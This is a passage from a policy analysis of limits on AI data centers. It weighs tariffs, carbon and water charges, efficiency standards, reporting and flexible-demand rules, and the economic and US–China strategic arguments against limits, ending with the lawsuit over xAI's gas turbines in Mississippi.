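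A large-load tariff on its own does little about capacity prices. It makes the data center pay for its line and substation, but the whole region reserves power plants in the same auction. The tariff helps indirectly if it removes projects that won't be built from the demand forecast.

### Charges for carbon and water

A carbon charge of $50 a tonne would cost the 100-megawatt example site about $11 million a year on the gas-heavy grid and $1.4 million on the clean one. Saving nearly $10 million a year is a reason to build on the clean grid, but the amount is small compared with a $3.2 billion investment, and an early grid connection is probably worth more than the saving.

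The European Union and a group of northeastern American states that includes New York already price power plants' emissions. They cap total emissions and require plants to hold a permit for every tonne, so data centers pay through their electricity bills. In principle, when a new data center makes a gas plant run harder under such a cap, another plant or factory has to emit less. Because the cap limits emissions directly, governments don't have to decide which data centers to allow. The cap doesn't cover emissions outside the system, and governments can loosen it if permits become expensive.

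Water prices would have to be very high to change how operators cool their buildings. The example site evaporates 154 million gallons a year, which would cost about $770,000 at $5 per thousand gallons. Dry coolers would save nearly all of that water but use 56,000 megawatt-hours more electricity, costing $3.4 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. At that electricity price, the operator would switch only if water cost about $22 per thousand gallons. A separate charge for capacity on the busiest day would be better targeted, because demand on that day forces a utility to expand its treatment works.

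### Efficiency and cooling standards

Several governments limit PUE directly. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, gives data centers that open from July 2026 two years to reach a PUE of 1.2. Older ones must reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. China's 2024 plan for the industry set a limit of 1.25 for new large sites and 1.2 for those in its national computing hubs. Singapore wants all its data centers to reach a PUE of 1.3 or less at full load within about ten years, and a WUE of 2 litres per kilowatt-hour or less.

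These limits mostly affect older and smaller sites. American AI data centers already average a PUE of about 1.15, so the German limit would not require a typical new one to change anything. A PUE limit also saves less electricity than it seems to at sites constrained by their grid connection. If a site with a 100-megawatt connection improves its PUE from 1.45 to 1.2, it can power 83 megawatts of computing equipment instead of 69. An owner who uses the extra capacity for more servers draws as much from the grid as before and gets about a fifth more computing.

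A strict PUE limit can also push operators toward evaporative cooling, which uses less electricity but more water. A limit on WUE can prevent this if it is tight enough. Singapore's isn't very tight, since a site that removes all its heat by evaporation can meet it with a WUE of about 1.5.

Southern Nevada has gone furthest on water. Since September 2023 the main water utility in the Las Vegas valley has refused to allow evaporative cooling in new commercial and industrial buildings. The region returns treated wastewater to Lake Mead and can take the same amount out again, but water that evaporates from a cooling tower is lost, so the rule targets consumption rather than withdrawal. The rule is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a roof has a cooling tower on it. Weitzman made a similar point about open-pit mines, where regulators can't measure how much pollution seeps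 out but can easily check whether the right equipment is installed. Cooling without evaporation uses more electricity, as in the two Nevada sites that Han and colleagues compared.

### Reporting rules

Officials need to know how much water a site uses on its hottest day to set a sensible limit or charge. Since 2024 the European Union has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report annually on their operations, including energy and water use. The public sees only national and EU-wide totals, which are useful for national planning but don't let a town compare two operators.

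American rules vary by state, and the industry has resisted some of them. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made data centers report their water use, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Minnesota adopted a narrower rule that year, requiring developers that plan to use more than 100 million gallons a year to consult state water officials before they apply for a permit. Officials then learn how much water a project would use while they can still refuse the permit, but only if the developer's forecast is honest.

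Reporting water and power use doesn't by itself reduce it, but it costs little. The only usual objection to limits that also applies to reporting is that the figures are trade secrets. That objection is weak for annual totals, though daily figures might reveal something about how heavily a company is using its chips.

### New generation, flexible demand and recycled water

A government can require a data center to add as much power to the grid as it takes out, as Ireland has done since December 2025. This protects other customers from capacity shortages better than a tariff does. By itself, it doesn't reduce electricity use or emissions, and emissions rise if the new plant burns gas. Also requiring new renewable power, as Ireland does, limits the rise.

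Flexible demand costs operators much less. Grids use much of their equipment only on a few very hot or cold days, so a data center that cuts its power use on those days adds little to the equipment they need. It can interrupt training, send users' requests to another site, or switch to batteries. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take about 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power plants if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity use, equivalent to 22 hours at full power. The estimate leaves out transmission bottlenecks, so the real figure is probably lower.

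A 2025 Texas law requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to let the grid operator cut off their power in an emergency. In October 2025 the Department of Energy asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to set rules for customers of 20 megawatts or more. The department suggested that these customers pay the full cost of upgrading the network, according to the law firm White & Case. It also proposed moving customers with flexible demand to the front of the connection queue, with studies that might take as little as 60 days.

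In June 2026 FERC told grid operators to accommodate large customers that bring generation or cut their use at peak times (Latitude Media, *FERC to grid operators*). After an extension, the operators had until mid-November to respond (Howland, 2026). There are no results yet. PJM's related scheme for data centers beside power plants probably won't be fully active until 2027 (Power Magazine, 2026).

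Operators can also meet a call to cut demand by starting their backup generators, which the pledge encourages. This helps the grid, but most of these generators burn diesel, and they would run on hot, still days when air pollution is often already bad. A rule on flexible demand should therefore define what counts as cutting demand, or it will relieve the grid partly by polluting the air that neighbors breathe.

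Recycled water has a similar limitation. Johor requires data centers that need extra cooling water to get it from a separate supply, and Google has cooled a site west of Atlanta with treated wastewater for years. This spares the drinking water system, including its capacity on peak days. But the cooling towers evaporate just as much water, and if the wastewater would otherwise have returned to the river, towns downstream get less. Recycled water works best on the coast, where the treated wastewater would have flowed into the sea.

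### Which conditions could slow AI

The table sorts the tools by what they change when companies comply and keep building.

| Tool | Total use of resources | Costs | Pace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-load tariff | About the same | Moves grid costs and risks from other customers to developers | Hardly affected |
| Ratepayer pledge | About the same | The same move, if companies keep their word | Hardly affected |
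| Carbon charge or cap | Lower emissions | Makes operators pay for pollution | Hardly affected |
| Ban on evaporative cooling | Much less water, somewhat more electricity | Operators pay | Slightly slower where power is scarce |
| PUE limit | Less electricity per calculation | Operators pay | Unchanged, or faster where power is scarce |
| Reporting | Unchanged | Small | Unchanged |
| New generation | Depends on the type of plant | Moves capacity costs to developers | Slower if equipment is scarce |
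| Flexible demand | Slightly less electricity | Saves other customers money | Probably faster |
| Recycled water | Less drinking water, the same evaporation | Operators usually pay | Unchanged |

Flexible demand may speed up AI because many projects are waiting for power. A site that accepts 22 lost hours a year and opens one year sooner gains far more operating time than it loses.

Charges have little effect on the pace of AI because electricity is a small part of what AI costs. If the owner of the example site spreads its $3.2 billion over five years, it spends $640 million a year on the site and about $42 million on electricity. Doubling the electricity price would raise the total yearly cost by about 6%. If customers responded to that increase as strongly as Demirer and colleagues found for single models on OpenRouter, use would also fall by about 6%. AI data centers' electricity use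 grew 50% in 2025, and two months of growth at that rate would make up the loss.

Conditions slow AI mainly when companies can't meet them by spending more. A cap on the total capacity that a grid may connect each year is one example, but a rule that seems only to raise costs can have the same effect. If every new data center campus had to bring its own power plant, developers would join the queue for gas turbines, and some would wait years. A state that adopted the rule only to protect household bills would then also delay AI projects until turbine makers could meet demand.

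## The argument that limits cost growth

Developers, construction unions and many governments warn that a place that limits data centers gives up economic growth. The warning rests on four claims:

1. Building data centers adds to economic output now.
2. The sites bring jobs and tax revenue to the places that host them.
3. The AI that runs in them will make the economy more productive.
4. A limit would destroy these gains, not just delay them or move them elsewhere.

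A claim can be true for a country and false for a town, or the other way round.

### Investment's share of growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a given period. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The government first estimated 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and stronger business investment in AI and software.

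It is harder to say how much of this growth comes from AI, because American companies buy much of the hardware abroad. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding household, business and government spending to exports, then subtracting imports. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $6 billion on servers from Taiwan. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion. Statisticians subtract imports because GDP measures only American production, not because imports harm the economy.

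In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), US Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen applied this method to investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computing equipment. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their estimates for two quarters, in percentage points of annual growth.

| Quarter | GDP growth | AI investment before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
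|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.2% | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 1.18 points | 0.73 points |

AI investment accounted for about a third of growth in early 2026. In late 2025 it contributed much less, but its share was roughly 70% because the economy was hardly growing. Shares of growth are misleading when growth is close to zero. The most famous claim on the subject, by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, has the same problem. Fortune (2025) reported his calculation that the American economy would have grown at a rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centers and information technology. He also did not subtract imports.

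Growth over a whole year gives a steadier picture. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, Knightley (2026) finds that technology investment accounted for 50% of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 on the broadest measure, which includes photocopiers and medical instruments. Counting only computers, software and data centers, and subtracting net imports, lowers the share to 36%. Knightley estimates AI's share at about a third, since some of that spending is unrelated to AI.

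In the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), a post by the economist Menzie Chinn. That would put AI's net contribution near zero in a quarter of very fast growth. But Chinn subtracts all chip imports, including those for other products, and leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, so the true contribution was probably positive, though well below what headlines about AI spending suggest.

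A limit on data centers would not remove all of this contribution. Software is one of its two largest parts in the Federal Reserve economists' figures, and companies can write software without building new data centers.

Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. The IEA forecasts that the five biggest technology investors will spend roughly $700 billion in 2026. If they spent the same in 2027, their spending would add nothing to that year's growth, even though construction would continue at the same pace. A cut to $600 billion would reduce growth that year, whether a pause caused it or the companies decided they had built enough.

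Limits could also affect growth through the stock market. Knightley estimates that gains in share prices since ChatGPT's release lead Americans to spend about $144 billion more a year, or 0.44% of GDP. A limit that made investors doubt AI companies' profits could reverse some of that increase. But the estimate is generous, because it attributes the entire $33 trillion rise in households' financial assets since late 2022 to AI.

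### What the boom pushes out

Data centers use workers, money, equipment and electricity that other people could use. When one kind of investment takes resources from another, economists call it crowding out. The cost of a limit is therefore the value of the data centers it prevents minus the value of what those resources would produce instead.

AI investment shows signs of crowding out other investment in the United States. According to Knightley, business investment outside technology fell year over year for six quarters in a row up to early 2026. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) reports that firms in several parts of the country can't find construction workers. The price of computers and related equipment, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, so hospitals and schools also pay more for their equipment.

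Homebuilding fell at a rate of 3.3% in the same quarter, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says that data centers squeezed it out. Baker attributes the fall to mortgage rates, which rose by more than a percentage point in a year. AI could still be partly responsible, since many analysts think heavy AI spending caused most of the rise in long-term interest rates. Baker doubts this and suggests that investors may expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rates higher. Other investment also fell because deportations reduced the construction workforce and a federal program that paid for chip factories wound down. So some of the decline would have happened without AI, but probably not all of it.

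Furman made a similar point about his own calculation, according to CRE Daily's *Data Centers Power Most Of US GDP Growth In 2025*. He said that without the AI boom, interest rates and energy costs might have been lower and other sectors might have grown a little faster.

Crowding out is more direct when the electricity grid is nearly full. Suppose a utility has 100 megawatts left to offer, and a data center with 150 permanent jobs takes all of it. A food factory that needs 20 megawatts and would employ 400 people then has to wait years for a connection or go elsewhere. The same 100 megawatts could have supplied five such factories, with 2,000 jobs in total. The district loses out only if the factories wanted to come, and in many towns the data center is the only applicant.

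The usual reply is that large customers share the grid's fixed costs. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) supports this, estimating that doubling data center capacity lowers residential electricity prices by 3.5%. But the effect on prices for businesses is much smaller, so factories gain little. By contrast, Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, found that electricity prices rose by about 5% after a data center opened in American counties where they could isolate the effect.

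Even where prices do fall, cheaper electricity is no use to a factory that can't get a connection.

### Jobs in the host county

Developers usually take their job totals from input-output models. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid explain that these models convert a project's budget into three kinds of jobs. Direct jobs are at the site, indirect jobs are at its suppliers, and induced jobs come from workers spending their wages. The total can be several times the number of people who will work at the data center.

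The economist Michael Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, objects that these models count gross jobs instead of net ones. If an electrician leaves a hospital project to work on a data center, the model counts a new job, though the region has the same number of electricians at work. To find the net effect, economists have to compare employment with the data center to an estimate of what employment would have been otherwise.

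Hicks compared Texas counties where data centers opened with other Texas counties, before and after each opening, from 2000 to 2024. His preliminary results show no reliable net increase in information-sector jobs. Data processing companies hired people, but other information businesses in the same counties seem to have lost about as many. But each opening added about 195 jobs in nonresidential building construction.

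Dany Bahar and Greg Wright used a stricter comparison, summarized in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. Developers choose places that are already growing, so comparing those places with average ones overstates the benefits of data centers. Bahar and Wright instead compared places that got a large data center with places where a developer announced one and then canceled it. Data processing employment rose by 56% over the first decade, which is only about 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, and home prices rose by 2 to 5%. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, but these results are not favorable to them.

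Yue and Zeng report much larger gains. They compared counties that got their first data center with similar counties that had none, and found that employment eventually rose by 4.1% in metropolitan counties and hardly at all in less populous ones. In a county with 200,000 jobs, 4.1% is 8,200 jobs. A site with a couple of hundred employees seems unlikely to have created that many, even if other data centers followed it, so many of these counties were probably going to grow anyway.

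Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to solve this problem by predicting where data centers would go from each county's distance from long-haul fiber-optic lines and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980, both of which predate the industry's boom. A 2.7-fold increase in a county's data center revenue raised total employment by 3.9% between 1995 and 2020. When they compared only counties in the same state, the effect fell to 2.6%, and they could no longer rule out zero. Some of the effect probably comes from other reasons that college cities have grown. Their finding on house prices held up better, with the same increase in revenue leading to a rise of 14 to 18 percentage points, which benefits homeowners but hurts renters and people hoping to buy.

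The estimates by Bahar and Wright, and by Hicks, seem the most credible because data centers employ few people and both estimates count only a few hundred jobs. All four studies mostly cover data centers smaller than the AI campuses companies build today.

Construction provides more work than operation. If 3,000 people build a campus over two years and 150 run it for 20, construction provides 6,000 person-years of work and operation 3,000. Alvarez and colleagues also find that the effect on construction jobs fades. The effect measured up to 2020 was about an eighth of the effect measured up to 2005. A region has to keep attracting new sites to keep its construction workers busy.

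Data centers create few permanent jobs per dollar invested. A 100-megawatt site that costs $3.2 billion and leads to 200 permanent jobs requires $16 million of investment per job, more than four times as much as the Jay project in Maine.

### Tax revenue and tax exemptions

A data center employs few people but contains billions of dollars' worth of equipment, so the main benefit to the local community is usually tax revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, has collected hundreds of millions of dollars a year from them, largely by taxing the computers as property. Owners replace their computers every few years, which keeps the taxable value high. A county can use this money to pay for schools or lower the tax on homes.

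States grant most of the costly exemptions. Virginia's sales tax exemption for equipment bought by qualifying data centers cost an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Brookings. The county can therefore do very well from an industry that costs the state a lot. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites figures from the research group Good Jobs First that put the projected cost of Texas's exemption at nearly $3.3 billion.

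Suppose a state with a 6% sales tax exempts a data center that buys $2 billion of servers and creates 200 permanent jobs. The state gives up $120 million, or $600,000 per job. If the owner replaces the servers five years later, the state gives up another similar sum without gaining jobs.

How much of this is a real loss depends on what companies would have done without the exemption. If 90% of Virginia's exempt purchases would have happened anyway, the state lost about $1.4 billion. If only half would have, it lost $800 million, and the data centers the exemption attracted paid other taxes that offset part of that.

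Brookings suggests that tax breaks have little effect on where the largest data centers are built. State incentives come to about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers, whose owners choose locations mainly for power, land and fiber. In counties with colocation sites, incentives reach 62% of investment. Tax breaks may well decide where colocation sites go, but those sites create the fewest jobs.

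Competition between states makes tax exemptions hard to repeal. If only Virginia ends its exemption, some developers may choose a neighboring state that still has one. But if every state ended its exemption at the same time, states would still differ in power, land and fiber, so most developers would build where they had already planned to, and every host state would collect the tax.

Several states have nevertheless turned against exemptions in 2026:

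- Maine's governor, Janet Mills, signed a law barring state tax incentives for data centers, although she vetoed the pause on building them.
- Arizona, Illinois and Ohio froze their tax incentives, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a law firm's alert for developers.
- Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, which once competed to offer the largest incentives, were reconsidering theirs, according to Brookings.

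The main complaints are that exemptions have become expensive and that states are paying for projects they would have got anyway. Voters also compare the cost with other public spending. Matthew Rodriguez, who co-founded a community group in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans saw officials closing their schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers". James Talarico, elected to the US Senate from Texas in November, wants the state to end its exemption, but that decision belongs to the Texas legislature.

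Ending a tax exemption doesn't limit building, because the state can still approve every site. Each site then contributes more revenue. Defenders of exemptions can't easily use tax revenue as an argument against limits, because states give up much of that revenue through the exemptions.

### Productivity and where the servers are

AI's effect on productivity could be worth far more than construction jobs or local taxes, but economists disagree widely about its size. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made one of the lowest well-known estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He multiplied two numbers:

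productivity gain = share of tasks that AI does more cheaply × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu assumed that within ten years companies would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's tasks and save about 14% on each, which gives a total gain of about 0.7% over the decade. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could raise American productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year if companies adopted it widely, which compounds to about 16% over ten years. The estimates aren't quite comparable, because Acemoglu's covers output from a given amount of labor and capital, while the bank's covers output per worker. But his formula shows roughly what assumptions each estimate requires.

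| Share of tasks AI does more cheaply | Average saving on those tasks | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 14% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% |
| 40% | 40% | 16% |

Acemoglu's share of tasks is probably too low, because it was based on what AI could do around 2023 and models have improved a lot since. Whether 40% is plausible depends on both what the models can do and how fast businesses reorganize their work. People who expect AI to take over scientific research think even the highest estimate is too low, because faster research would raise growth in every industry.

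The productivity gains from AI have not yet clearly shown up in national figures. In experiments, people consistently do particular tasks faster with AI, according to Soto and colleagues. Industries more exposed to AI have faster productivity growth, but they already had it before, and the gap has not clearly widened. One reason may be bottlenecks. If programmers write code 10% faster but testing takes as long as before, the company may not release its software any sooner. In addition, most firms that use AI still use it lightly, and earlier technologies of this kind took years to raise measured productivity.

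In late October, Baker expected productivity growth of slightly over 2% for the third quarter, well below the pace of the 1990s technology boom. The government later raised its estimate of output growth by 0.9 points, so the final figure will probably be nearer 3%, but one quarter is weak evidence for either side.

The productivity gains from AI go mostly to the people and firms that use it, wherever the servers are. An accountant in Maine can use a model running in Virginia and get answers almost as fast as from a server next door. A state that refuses data centers therefore gives up almost none of AI's productivity benefits, as long as others build enough of them. Some machines do need responses within milliseconds, and some laws require companies to keep data inside a country, but neither is likely to matter much to an American state that can use servers in a neighboring state.

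A national limit is different because it could reduce total compute. If upgrades and projects already under way supply half of normal growth, as assumed earlier, a 12-month halt to new permits would delay AI by about three months. If AI's benefits arrived three months later throughout the decade, the American economy of about $32 trillion would lose about $120 billion of output a year at Goldman Sachs' rate of gain and about $5 billion at Acemoglu's. Both estimates assume that AI's use is delayed as much as its capability. The loss would be smaller if businesses were still learning to use existing models, and larger if a shortage of chips kept people from using AI at all.

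### What a town, a state and a country stand to lose

A town that refuses a data center usually does lose the gains, since the tax revenue is gone even if the company builds in the next county. The amount at stake depends on the town's size. If a site pays $10 million a year in property tax, that is $2,000 per household in a county of 5,000 households but only $67 in a county of 150,000. So a small rural county may have a strong financial reason to accept a site even though it can expect few lasting jobs. It has much less reason if it gives up most of the tax to attract the developer. AI's contribution to national output and productivity should hardly affect the town's decision, because its residents get their share of those gains either way.

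A state loses less than its towns do when projects move, since a project that moves to another county in the state still employs state residents and pays state taxes. The state loses revenue when a project leaves the state, but it loses less if it exempts such projects from sales tax. States with spare power and no exemption would lose the most from a pause. A state with no spare power and a generous exemption may even gain from one, if the power a project would have used goes to a manufacturer that employs more people.

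Local jobs matter less for a country as a whole. When builders are already short of workers, as they are now in much of the United States, most of the people who would have built data centers can find other construction work. In a recession many of them could not, and a limit would eliminate more jobs. The country would also lose investment, but much less than companies plan to spend, because some of that spending goes to imports and some displaces other investment.

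Lost productivity is therefore the strongest part of the national case against limits, but how much it matters depends on how long a limit lasts. A one-year halt mostly delays AI's benefits, while a permanent cap could prevent some of them. Even under a permanent cap, companies could still rent computing capacity abroad and make better use of the chips they have.

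## The argument that limits cost strategic position

A country that limits its data centers can rent computing capacity abroad, and its economy may lose little. Its defense ministry may still object, because a foreign owner can cut off rented capacity in a crisis. The strategic argument against limits goes like this:

1. The country with the most compute will have the most capable AI.
2. The most capable AI brings military and economic power.
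3. Rival countries will not limit their own data centers.
4. A country that limits its data centers will therefore lose power to its rivals.

People who make this argument may mean different losses. A country that sets limits may fall behind a rival, which for the United States usually means China. It may come to depend on foreign-controlled data centers. Or it may lose sites to its allies, as the Netherlands would if a Dutch limit sent a campus to France, with no gain to China.

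### American and Chinese compute

Analysts compare AI sites in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100 (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). By this measure, China's biggest sites are far smaller than America's. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a report for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study an Inner Mongolia campus belonging to Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

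A campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, has about 50% more compute than Horinger. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, may use it. The Chinese figures below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), and the Colossus 2 figure is calculated from the 7%.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment | Projected H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | About 1.2 million | – | – |
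| Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 MW | 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 141,000 in early 2028 |

If the record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, it will pass 5 million in early 2028. Horinger would then have about 3% of the record, and Ulanqab would still have a little over a tenth.

National totals are less certain. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, reported in May that Inner Mongolia had about 17% of China's AI compute, roughly as much as xAI's older Colossus 1 campus in Memphis. That would put China's total at about six times that of Colossus 1. Chinese companies also rent about 1 million H100-equivalents of compute abroad this year, which could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews, which cites the South China Morning Post.

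### Chips or power

China has plenty of electricity. It uses about 10,000 TWh a year, roughly two and a half times as much as the United States, and adds far more generating capacity each year. Tian and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that this growth could help China narrow the gap in AI. DeepSeek plans a data centre of roughly one gigawatt at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, where electricity is cheap, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Trivium calculates that Inner Mongolia's plans would expand the region's computing infrastructure more than tenfold.

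China is short of chips because American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out and make it harder for Chinese companies to manufacture their own. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not make enough for China.

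One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories produce more, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two suggests that Nvidia's advantage in total compute will roughly halve in two years but remain very large.

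Huawei's chips also use more power for the same work. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt. A megawatt would run around 770 actual H100s, which Nvidia launched in 2022, because a server full of them needs about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. A country with spare electricity can tolerate this inefficiency if it can get enough chips. Chinese chips are also held back by their programming tools, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable and poorly documented.

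The two countries therefore face different shortages. In the United States, companies can buy chips but often have to wait for power and buildings, so a pause on data centers would worsen a shortage that China hardly has. This difference is the best evidence for the strategic argument. A participant in the 2025 forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thought China had a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 if it mastered advanced chipmaking while American companies ran short of power.

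But a pause on building American data centers would not stop Nvidia from making chips, and its effect would depend heavily on who bought the chips those sites could not use. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. A pause combined with looser export controls would therefore help China far more than a pause alone. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill addresses part of this problem by including export restrictions.

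### What a one-year pause would do to the lead

America's lead in models is much smaller than its lead in compute. In a newsletter in *AI*, the technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026) put the lead in models at three to six months until recently and now sees it stretching to nine. He attributes China's closeness to smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and training on the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved to block all three.

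This weakens the first premise, because a country with a small fraction of its rival's compute has stayed within months of it. A lead of only months also leaves little room for delay. But a delay may shrink the lead by less than its full length, because a rival that learns from the leader has less to learn when the leader slows down.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper, models this with a leader and a follower. Each makes progress through its own research, which speeds up as its models improve and as it gets more compute. The paper assumes the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles the pace. The follower also picks up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

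With constant research speeds, the time the follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio, when the leader stops, of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research. If a follower is six months behind and gets about 80% of its progress from diffusion, *u* is about 3.9 and δ is about 13%, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

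The same formulas apply if the leader only slows down. The table assumes a starting lead of six months and uses the earlier estimates that a one-year halt to new permits delays progress by about three months and a one-year freeze on compute by about six.

| Limit lasting one year | Progress the leader loses | Lead left if the rival learns nothing from the leader | Lead left with diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
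| Halt to new permits | 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| No growth in compute | 6 months | None | 3 months |
| No progress at all | 12 months | 6 months behind | None |

Diffusion halves the loss in the first two rows. Once the leader returns to full speed, it regains most of the lost lead within about a year. Without diffusion, a halt to permits could eliminate an initial lead of only three months.

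On these estimates, a one-year halt to permits would shrink America's lead but probably not put China ahead. A limit lasting many years is much riskier, because China would keep adding chips and power while American capacity stood still, and its own research might not stay as slow as the table assumes. If Washington succeeds in blocking Chinese companies from copying American models and renting chips, American advances will spread to China more slowly, and the lead will become longer but more dependent on compute.

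How much a delay of a few months matters depends on whether an early lead grows over time. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) quotes the researcher Lennart Heim's view that "compute advantage compounds into a broader economic advantage over time". For most uses, a short lead in models should matter less than how quickly companies and armies adopt them, and adoption can take years. People who expect AI to automate AI research disagree, because a developer that automated it a few months before its rivals might pull far ahead. They have the strongest reason to worry about a short delay, but many of them are also among those most worried that the race itself is dangerous.

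The fear of losing to a rival doesn't justify building data centers everywhere. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. A national limit could exempt a few dozen very large projects that developers need for training, and still let a county refuse the next 50-megawatt campus. The drawback is that the exempted sites would be those with the biggest local footprints.

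### Depending on foreign compute

Renting compute abroad can be risky, as Chinese companies have found. They came to depend on foreign data centers, and Washington then moved to cut off their access. A European or Asian country that relies on American data centers could face the same treatment in a trade dispute, though this is less likely for an ally.

Hosting data centers removes only part of this dependence. Johor has many, but foreign companies own or rent most of them, and American chip rules can still determine what they run. To be sure of access, a country needs some compute that its own government or companies control, a stock of chips, and models it has the right to use. It needs much less compute than the AI industry wants to build, because hospitals, tax offices and armed forces mostly run existing models rather than train new ones.

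This version of the argument supports exempting or subsidizing a small number of domestic sites. It gives a government little reason to approve a foreign company's campus that serves users elsewhere, unless approval comes with a guaranteed share of the computing capacity.

### Losing sites to allies

If American companies respond to a limit by building in Canada or Norway, they still have the compute, and the United States and its allies lose little ground to China. The United States loses construction work and tax revenue, which are economic losses. It also gives up some control, because the host country can regulate the site, tax it or restrict its power supply.

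The danger depends on which country hosts the site. A site in a close ally poses little danger, but chips and models are harder to guard in a country that also trades heavily with China. A government worried about this can attach security conditions to its export licenses. Allies can also agree on common rules for water, power and prices, so that developers gain less by moving. Building faster at home would keep more sites there, but if every ally did so, they would mostly compete with one another.

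### Gas turbines and national security

Officials can also use the strategic argument to excuse a site from ordinary environmental law. The clearest test so far is a lawsuit over the gas-fired power plant that xAI built to run Colossus 2. The plant is in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis.

The NAACP, the American civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which allows citizens to take polluters to court, alleging that the company installed turbines without air permits. By April there were at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts, and they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The count had reached 57 by mid-May, according to court filings cited in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. Earthjustice,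 the law firm representing the NAACP, now puts potential emissions at more than 5,000 tons. Both emissions figures are the plaintiffs' estimates of what the plant could emit, and actual emissions may be lower.

xAI relied on advice from Mississippi's environmental regulator, which told it in 2025 that the turbines needed no permits. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

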